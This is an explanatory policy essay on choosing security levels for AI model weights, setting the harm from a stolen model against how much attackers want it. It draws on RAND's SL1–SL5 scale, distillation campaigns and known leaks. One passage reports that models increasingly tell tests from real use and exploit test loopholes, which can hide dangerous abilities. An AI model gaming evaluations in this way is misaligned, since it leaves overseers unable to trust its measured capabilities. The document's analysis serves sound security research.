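# Attacker interest and model hazard as grounds for setting the security level of AI model weights

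## Model weights, security levels and the question of what sets them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that determine what it can do. Developers that keep a model private let customers use it through an app or a paid interface, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Criminals, rival companies and foreign states may want a copy, so developers protect weights at graded security levels. They usually use a five-level scale from the US research organisation RAND, which defines each level by the attackers it should stop. Each higher level costs more and hinders research more, so someone has to decide which models need which level. Two considerations are how much harm a thief could do with the model and how much states and criminals want it. For some models these lead to different levels, and the model's security then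 depends on which consideration is chosen.

### What a thief gets

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text by running its input through a long chain of arithmetic. The weights are numbers in that arithmetic, set during training by repeated adjustment on huge amounts of text. The finished weights are stored as a file, which is terabytes in size for frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day). *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on this file because it is the product of everything expensive about a model, namely the data, research and computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An estimate from the same period put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

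Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. The thief still needs chips and must know the model's architecture, the structure of its calculations, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, contrasts stolen weights with a stolen training method. The weights can be used at once, while the method is valuable only to a thief who has the data, chips and engineers to apply it, or who has a buyer with them.

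Stolen weights also work without the developer's safeguards. Request filters, account monitoring and bans on abusive users all run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a thief who runs the model elsewhere. Safety fine-tuning, which is extra training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this reason for tightening its own security, writing that "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". A developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

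### Theft, open release and distillation

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can do what a thief could do with stolen weights, including running it unmonitored and stripping out its refusals. Open release differs from theft in that the developer makes the decision, ideally after weighing the risks against the benefits, and everyone gets the weights on the same day, including researchers and people who build defences. After a theft, the attacker is at first the only outsider with a copy. Open release also removes the need to keep that model's weights secure, since, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies of a public file has no value.

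Distillation imitates a model's abilities without access to its weights. A rival sends the model a large number of requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This saves the rival less than stealing the weights would, because it must supply its own computing and carry out its own training run. RAND still lists distillation among the routes of attack on weights, because it defined its subject as theft, copying or mimicry. Securing the servers that store the weights does not stop a paying customer from recording the answers, so a developer with excellent file security could still lose much of a model's value this way. To defend against distillation, developers have to monitor and limit requests.

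### The RAND scale

RAND based its security scale on what attackers can do. Its researchers first used interviews with 32 experts in security and AI, along with published cases, to define five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each describing an attacking operation by its people, time, money and existing access. They then listed 38 methods of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, in nine categories, and scored how feasible each method is for each capacity on a scale of 1 to 5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the capacity with the same number, so SL3 is the protection that should stop OC3.

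| Security level | Operations it should stop | Upper size of such an operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
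| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means but real access | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, with the resources of a state | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
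| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of targets |

The budget rises unevenly, by tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The categories describe operations rather than organisations, so the same state can appear at OC4 or OC5 depending on the priority it gives the target.

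Each level is a goal, and for each RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of measures that a system meeting the goal would probably need. Each measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company defending against criminals rather than a major state can reasonably leave them aside. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND accordingly words its claims more cautiously at higher levels, from a system that "can likely thwart" amateurs at SL1 to one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations at SL5.

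RAND's scale remains the common reference in 2026. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted all ten definitions unchanged and built a parallel scale for research ideas from them. In April, Google adopted a standard called "Security Level 2+". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. In December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

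### From a measure to a requirement

A statement such as "this model is at SL3" describes how hard the model is to steal. Whether the model needs more or less security than that is a separate question, and RAND wrote that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their own scale as showing roughly what it takes if an organisation wants to protect a given asset against a given class of attacker.

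RAND had to touch on this question to say which models its advice was for. It excluded models whose weights are "not deemed critical to secure", and named danger to public safety as one reason for deeming a model's weights critical. Another is probably the commercial motive that companies have always had, which RAND's introduction mentions. The report's 2026 successor also leaves the question open. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organisations to weigh an asset's value and its potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Yet in their example, a company holds its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2 because attackers are likelier to go after the weights. How likely attackers are to target an asset is a separate question from how much harm its misuse could do, and nothing in the scale ranks one above the other.

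RAND left developers to decide which security level each model needs in their own policies, now generally called frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines such a framework as a set of protocols, usually in if-then form, that commits a developer to particular safeguards once its models reach particular thresholds. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework.

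The "if" is normally a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability. To set thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as a biological or chemical attack or a large cyberattack, and then the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. When a model reaches a threshold, Google recommends a security level for its weights. It allows exceptions, for instance where the security already matches what other models of similar ability or risk receive. Google also notes that the framework covers only severe risks from powerful capabilities, and that other security considerations may call for stricter protection.

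Security levels are usually set by testing a model's abilities and judging from the results how much harm it could do. A test of what a model knows about pathogens is evidence of how much damage it could help someone do. But it gives no direct evidence on whether a foreign state is about to commit a thousand people and a billion dollars to stealing the model, which is the kind of operation RAND uses to define SL5. Basing the security level on harm therefore requires a further argument, either that dangerous models attract powerful thieves or that the harm alone justifies the protection, regardless of who might try to steal the model.

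### Harm, loss and gain

Three quantities tend to run together when people call a model's weights "valuable" or "sensitive".

Model hazard is the harm to the public that a theft would cause beyond what could happen without it. Bengio and colleagues use a similar comparison for the release of models. Their term is marginal risk, which counts only the danger added to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Owner's loss is the sales, lead over competitors and reputation that the developer would lose. Attacker interest is how much a particular attacker would gain from having the weights, and so how much effort it will put into getting them.

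In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, distinguished the owner's loss from the danger to others. She said that a company whose weights are stolen loses very expensive intellectual property, but she thought it far more serious that the thief can remove the safety training and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a related point about research ideas. When a broad improvement spreads to rivals, the company that found it usually suffers commercially, but the effect on society may be good or bad, and experts disagree about which.

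The three can differ widely, as they would for a hypothetical company that sells short AI-generated video clips made to a customer's description. The company has spent tens of millions of dollars on training, and its clips look slightly better than anyone else's, but generators nearly as good are free to download. A theft could ruin the company, so the owner's loss is very large. A struggling competitor would gain a great deal because it could avoid the cost of training. A foreign intelligence agency that already has an adequate generator would gain almost nothing.

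The hazard from a stolen copy is real but small. Criminals use AI-made content for fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, and a stolen copy would have no filter to prevent this. But free generators can already do most of it, and only the extra harm counts. The hazard can also stay the same when the company's loss from a theft changes. If the company withdrew the product next year, a theft would cost it much less, but a fraudster could do just as much with the weights as before.

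The security level for this generator depends on which quantity is used to set it. If the company considered only its own loss, it would add security as long as each further step saved it more than it cost. If it considered attacker interest, it would plan for the competitor's hired spies, and RAND places industrial espionage in OC3, which points to SL3. A public authority that considered hazard might see no reason to demand more than good ordinary practice, roughly RAND's SL2, and perhaps no reason to demand anything.

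The quantity used to set the security level also affects who should set it. A company that protects its own sales bears the cost of both security and a theft, so outsiders have little reason to overrule it. Where the harm would fall on the public, the company still pays for the security but bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to choose too little protection. RAND warned in 2024 that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation. Most frameworks are still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have government agencies set the hazard levels and the safeguards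 for each.

The required level is the security level that a rule or policy says a particular model must have. Two questions about it need to be settled. The first is whether it should depend on the harm to the public, the loss to the owner, the gain to the thief, or some combination of these. The second is whether the answer binds only developers that have adopted it as their own policy, or every developer with such a model, including those that disagree.

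## Model hazard: the harm a stolen model could do

Model hazard, the harm to the public that a theft would add, is the difference between two forecasts:

hazard = E[public harm, given a theft] − E[public harm, given no theft]

E stands for the expected amount, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each forecast assumes either that a theft happens or that it doesn't, so the hazard doesn't depend on the chance of a theft. A model has the same hazard on a disconnected computer in a vault as on an unsecured laptop.

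The no-theft forecast is well above zero for most kinds of harm, because criminals already have search engines, open-weight models and whatever gets past the filters on paid services. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, makes the same marginal-risk comparison for open release and includes weights that are already public in the baseline. For theft, the baseline should also include the developer's release plans. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone who stole the weights during the delay would have had them at most two weeks early.

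When hazard is measured against a baseline, it can fall while the public is in more danger than before. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and one of the models leaks, the hazard of the other four drops at once. NTIA warns that its comparison does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

### Who holds the copy and what else they need

The harm a stolen model could do depends on who has it. A state with its own weapons laboratories would learn little from the model's advice on pathogens, while a small terrorist group might learn a great deal. For cyberattacks, the state may be more dangerous, because it has the staff to use the model against thousands of targets at once. The first thief may also sell or leak the copy, so a forecast of the harm has to include everyone who could end up with it.

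A thief still needs computing power to run a stolen model. NTIA notes that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, which gives authorities some chance of interrupting their use. The price of running a model is a weaker obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A thief would pay for chips rather than pay these list prices, but sums of this size would not deter a criminal group.

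What an attacker needs besides the model depends on the type of attack. A hacker needs a computer and a target, while someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. An improvement in a model's knowledge therefore leads to harm more readily in hacking than in biology, although the worst biological attacks could do far more damage.

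### How far open models trail closed ones

The hazard also depends on what anyone can download for free. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by the time since a closed model first did what the best open model does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

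Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag was six months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

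Part of the disagreement comes from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. It also points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. A thief inside a company's servers could therefore take an unreleased model, whose lead over open models would be longer than any of these figures.

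A model's lag in general ability is also only a rough guide to its lag in dangerous abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks, while the open models it had tested through most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. It considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it ran fewer simulations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reported that by October GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking and was six to seven months behind. AISI cautions against applying its results to other abilities, so these figures don't establish the lag in biology.

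The choice of lag can change the hazard severalfold. Suppose a stolen model would cause ten extra serious cyberattacks a month until an open model matches it. With a lag of three months the theft adds 30 attacks, and with a lag of ten months it adds 100. If open models close the gap steadily instead of all at once, both figures roughly halve. Some rules exempt models that are no better than public ones, which amounts to treating their lag as zero. Multiplying a monthly rate by the lag doesn't work for a single catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, where a few weeks' head start might be enough to cause it.

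### Changes after the theft

A thief can make a stolen copy more dangerous than the model the developer tested. The simplest change is to remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it answers. A thief can apply new methods of this kind to weights stolen earlier.

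Further training can make a model much better at hacking, as two of Z.ai's releases show. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai announced that it had kept GLM-5.2's base model and that the whole improvement came from further training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the new model could build complete, working attacks on its own. The same ability had led their employer, Anthropic, to restrict its Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model at hacking. Anyone who had GLM-5.2's weights in June therefore had the starting point for a much more dangerous model. Z.ai also had the engineers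 and chips to make that model, which a rival company or a state could match but a criminal gang probably could not.

Meanwhile, defenders can reduce the harm a stolen copy could do by fixing the software flaws it could exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to trusted security teams, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But fixes reach users slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

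People disagree about whether open models speed up defence more than attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. Its chief executive says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot.

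A stolen model's hazard falls towards zero when open models catch up with it, because everyone else then has the same ability. This justifies relaxing the protection of the old weights, even though the public is no safer.

### How developers and governments estimate hazard

Developers cannot observe in advance the harm a stolen model could do, so they infer it from tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind turns a capability threshold into a test. Researchers choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous abilities, set a score at which misuse becomes possible, and test the model. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer argues that it lacks the abilities and needs no special protection.

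Trials with people come closer to measuring hazard as defined. Typically, one group of novices attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet, and the difference in their success is an estimate of how much the model helps. Experts may also read a model's plans and judge whether they would work. Such trials are slow, and researchers studying weapons have to substitute a harmless task for the real one.

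UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, the forerunner of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* in July 2026, days before the model's weights were due to become public. The testers gave models 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and recorded how far each model got towards a working attack. They also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. They ran the American closed models with the outer safeguards switched off, which is also how a thief would run them.

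| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (about to be open) | Strongest closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws on which the model reached the most serious outcome, out of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

The gap between the last two columns approximates what a thief in July would have gained over someone who waited for the free download. It measures ability, and the test results can't be used to convert 11.5 extra steps into a number of attacks or victims. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had built a route through it. All the models started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. UK AISI and CAISI also call the results preliminary, and their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based only on the browser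 test.

Biology tests are further removed from the harm a model could do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes descriptions of several new biology tests from the system card for GPT-6.2, the report OpenAI published alongside the model. For one test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. This measures whether the model could help a researcher choose what to try, which would benefit both vaccine researchers and weapon-makers.

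SecureBio, an external biosecurity organisation, tested the same model, including a version without any biological safeguards. That version is probably the closest available stand-in for a stolen copy whose refusals the thief has removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability.

Several of the known errors would make a model look safer than it is. Shah and colleagues point out that a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices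 make biological weapons. A developer with that result knows that the hazard might be large but has little idea how large.

### The argument for setting the level by hazard

The case for basing security levels on hazard is that public rules on weight security exist to prevent harm to the public. Security is costly, so the rules should require more of it only where it prevents more harm. A given increase in security prevents more harm when the model is more dangerous, so the required level should rise with hazard. Google's and Anthropic's capability thresholds broadly follow this reasoning.

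The claim about purpose fits most public rules, but a government may also want to keep a technological lead over a rival state, and a theft could end that lead without hurting anyone. The government could count the lost lead as a public harm, but tests of a model's hacking or biology abilities would not measure it. The claim is weaker for a company's own policy, since a company is entitled to protect its sales.

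Few people would dispute that strong security has drawbacks. If it had none, every developer could hold every model at SL5 and nobody would need a rule for choosing a level. One drawback is that it hinders safety work, because certain kinds of safety research require direct access to the weights, as AISI says of its own research.

The argument that a more hazardous model needs more protection assumes that someone will try to steal it. Suppose better security cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 5% for two models, one twice as hazardous as the other. It then prevents twice as much expected harm for the more hazardous model. But if nobody is trying to steal that model, the same spending on it prevents no harm.

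Critics can also object that a hazard label may arrive too late, because a thief can take the weights while testing is still under way. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, so the weights existed for at least 18 days without a finished assessment from that team. NTIA raises the same problem about open release, where evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after the weights are public. Shah and colleagues propose forecasting when a model will reach a threshold and preparing the protection beforehand. This helps if progress is gradual, as they assume, and if the forecast allows for later training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3.

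Tests can miss some of a model's dangerous abilities, so a developer should leave a margin for error when it sets the security level. It can base the level on the worst harm that its tests fail to rule out, and accept that some harmless models will get expensive protection. As uncertainty grows, more models end up at the high levels, and the rule saves less money compared with giving every model strong protection.

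The remaining objection is that a model's hazard doesn't show whether anyone will try to steal it. Supporters of basing security on hazard can reply that a developer can test its own model now, whereas thieves hide their plans, and that one successful thief is enough to cause the harm. This reply is persuasive for a model that could help kill millions of people, because even a small chance of theft would justify a great deal of security. It is much less persuasive for a model that could help a fraudster steal somewhat more money, because the right amount of security then depends heavily on how many fraudsters are trying to get the model.

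## Attacker interest: who wants the weights and how much

Nobody steals a model's weights without some reason to think the attempt worthwhile, and attacker interest measures how strong that reason is for a particular attacker. An attacker who fails, or never tries, can still use an open-weight model, distil a closed one or train its own. Only the improvement over the best of these alternatives counts as a gain. For a single attempt, this gives

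interest = p × (G − A) − C − R

G is what the weights would be worth to the attacker, and A is what the attacker's best alternative would be worth after paying for it. The chance of success is p, the cost of the attempt is C, and R is the expected harm to the attacker from getting caught, which could mean prison, sanctions or a diplomatic crisis. An attacker who reasons this way goes ahead if the result is positive.

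Suppose a company would value a competitor's weights at $200 million but could get $150 million of that value through distillation. Stealing the weights would gain it another $50 million, so an attempt with a one-in-five chance of success is worth $10 million. If the operation costs $3 million and the expected penalty is $4 million, the company comes out $3 million ahead. If a better open model then raises the value of the alternative to $170 million, the attempt is worth only $6 million. That is less than the $7 million in expected costs, so the company has no reason to try.

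Better security lowers p and raises C, so attackers may rarely try to steal a well-guarded model even if many of them want it. A developer choosing a security level therefore has to look mainly at G − A, which doesn't depend on how secure the weights are.

### What different attackers would gain

A state could use stolen weights for spying, hacking or military work, or to help its own AI industry catch up. Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a thief saves the cost of training and can also modify the model and build on it. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, which matters more for some purposes than others. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's 2024 study, said that a theft might still put a country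 years ahead of where it would have been. He added that someone who wants to do something terrible with a model doesn't need the newest one.

The most valuable target for a state may be a model that the developer hasn't released. Banerjee, in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind in AI could catch up much more easily by stealing it. But the country would need enough chips to run many copies alongside its experiments, and with too few it would get only part of the benefit. Using a stolen model to write hacking tools or analyse intercepted messages would take far less computing power.

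States can also get much of what they want from ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, that used Claude to attack Ukrainian and European government bodies. Anthropic eventually detected and disrupted the operation. With stolen weights, the group could have continued, and no American company would have seen its requests. A spy agency may value this secrecy more than any gain in ability.

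A rival company that stole the weights would save the cost of training, but it could hardly sell the model openly. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any product it suspects is a copy. He also argues that a thief with fewer chips couldn't match the owner's prices, and that the weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it. A rival would probably gain more by using the weights privately, for instance to produce training data for its own model without paying for requests or having its accounts closed.

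Criminals might find extortion the easiest way to profit. Anthropic's report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The same threat would work with weights, and the thief wouldn't need chips to make it. Banerjee mentions that a state might pay more than $100 million for weights, but doubts they would be worth that much while open models trail by only a few months. Criminals who just want to use a good model have cheaper options. One attacker in Anthropic's report stole a victim's access key for a paid AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

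An employee who already works with the weights needs little effort or money to take them, and may do so for a reward too small to justify an outside operation. That reward could be money, a position abroad or revenge on the employer. If a foreign agency recruits the employee, the agency can add to the reward, so its interest in the weights matters too.

Hobbyists may want an unreleased model out of curiosity, and some activists think all models should be public. Few of them could run a frontier model on their own equipment, but someone who only wants to publish the weights doesn't need to. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that such people could break into a leading developer. He also thinks states have good reason not to publish what they steal, since publishing would reveal the theft and cause diplomatic trouble.

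### The owner's loss and the thief's gain

A thief's gain can be very different from the developer's loss. If a spy agency copies the weights and uses them in secret, the developer may lose no customers. An activist who posts the weights online earns nothing but could destroy the developer's income from the model. The two amounts are closest when the thief is a competitor, because it takes customers from the developer. They are also linked in extortion, since the ransom a developer will pay depends on how much it stands to lose.

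The cost of training a model is a poor guide to what its developer loses in a theft or what the thief gains. The developer has already spent the money and still has its own copy of the weights. The training cost limits the thief's gain only if the thief could have trained an equivalent model itself. A company with plenty of chips and engineers wouldn't pay more for stolen weights than it would cost to train its own model, but a government that can't buy enough chips might pay much more.

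For this reason a developer can't infer attacker interest from its own accounts. The model a foreign agency most wants may be one that earns little or that the company has decided not to sell. Insurance or accounting figures for the value of the weights would measure the owner's loss but not the agency's gain.

### How interest enters RAND's scale

On RAND's scale, a state's priorities decide whether its operation counts as OC4 or OC5, so the choice between SL4 and SL5 depends largely on how badly a state wants the model. RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out OC5 operations infrequently. A developer that aims for SL5 is therefore preparing for the possibility that its model will be among a state's few top targets.

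Attacker interest also affects the feasibility scores that RAND used to assign protective measures to security levels. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with a given method. Their estimate had to cover whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be "willing to move forward" given the costs and risks. A method that a state could use but would find too risky therefore gets a lower score, and the corresponding security level may leave out a defence against it.

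However, RAND collected one set of scores for frontier weights in general, so the scores don't distinguish a model that every intelligence agency wants from one that few attackers want. The scores also describe a single attempt, and RAND points out that the chance of a successful theft is higher if many attackers try. If 20 attackers each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. A popular target may therefore need more protection even if none of its attackers is exceptionally capable.

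RAND explains that states build reusable tools and infrastructure, so attacking another target costs them far less than developing the attack from scratch. Even moderate interest could therefore be enough for a state to make an attempt.

### Leaks and thefts on record

In most known leaks of model weights, someone published the weights. In October 2022, an intruder took code and image-generation models from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and the files soon spread through file-sharing networks. People wanted the stolen models even though Stable Diffusion, the open model NovelAI had built its generator on, was free.

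In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. These are the two leaks in RAND's count. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights, so the leaks are weak evidence of how hard an outsider would work to get them. They do show that some people will publish weights for no obvious profit.

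None of the three cases is evidence that states lack interest. A spy agency has every reason to hide a theft, so state thefts are less likely to become known than public leaks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record will therefore overrepresent hobbyists relative to states.

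Thieves have also taken other secrets from AI companies. Toner describes a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging, in which the attacker obtained information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of Google's secrets to benefit China's national AI programme, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). Toner calls him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act.

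Much of what Ding took concerned Google's AI chips, and none of these three cases is known to have involved a frontier model's weights. The cases show that people will commit crimes to get AI companies' secrets, but leave unclear whether the thieves preferred those secrets to the weights or just found them easier to reach.

The evidence that states have tried to steal weights themselves is weaker. Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that a Chinese cyber-espionage group sent personalised deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. The group was clearly trying to get into OpenAI, but it could have been after something other than weights. Mahmood also repeats a claim from a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. The insiders may be right, but the claim includes no details of which models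 were stolen, when or by whom.

### What the distillation campaigns reveal

The best-documented interest in American models comes from companies that copy them through distillation. In a February 2026 report that Toner cites, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. In April, the White House accused groups based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributed 151 million training queries to Alibaba alone.

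On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA (the cybersecurity agency) jointly warned about these campaigns. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

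If the accusations are right, these companies value the abilities of American models highly enough to break the owners' rules to get them. That doesn't mean they would break into a data centre to steal weights, which is a serious crime and takes different skills. A company caught distilling a model may lose its accounts or face a lawsuit. A government can also know about the campaigns without directing them, and its knowledge doesn't show whether Chinese intelligence would give a developer's weights top priority.

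Distillation is also an alternative to theft. The better it works, the less a company would gain by stealing the weights. If developers block it, theft becomes more attractive, so a developer that improves its defences against distillation may need to improve the security of its weights at the same time.

How well distillation works is in dispute. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that copying is the likely explanation. Toner argues that distillation can speed up or replace only parts of a developer's training process, and is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Her view seems better supported. A steady gap could also appear if both countries' developers improved at similar rates, for instance because they read the same published research. If she is right, an attacker could still get a great deal from the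 weights that distillation doesn't provide.

### The argument for setting the level by interest

The case for basing security levels on attacker interest starts from the fact that attackers choose their targets. Security only prevents thefts that someone attempts, and it has to withstand the effort the attacker makes. SL3 will probably not protect a model from a state's top-priority operation, but if only amateurs ever try to steal that model, most of the money spent on going beyond SL1 was unnecessary. Supporters conclude that a developer should work out who will try to steal a model and how hard they will try, and then choose the level that stops them.

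Some security experts already base the security level they call for on the attacker they have in mind. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 for being below SL3. Faisal reports that she said this was "well below what you need" against a highly capable state such as China.

A developer can take this approach only if it knows something about its attackers, and much of that knowledge is secret. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model, according to an unnamed source quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised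 Chinese access with it. If both accounts are accurate, Anthropic had to protect its model without hearing about a threat that had helped shape government policy.

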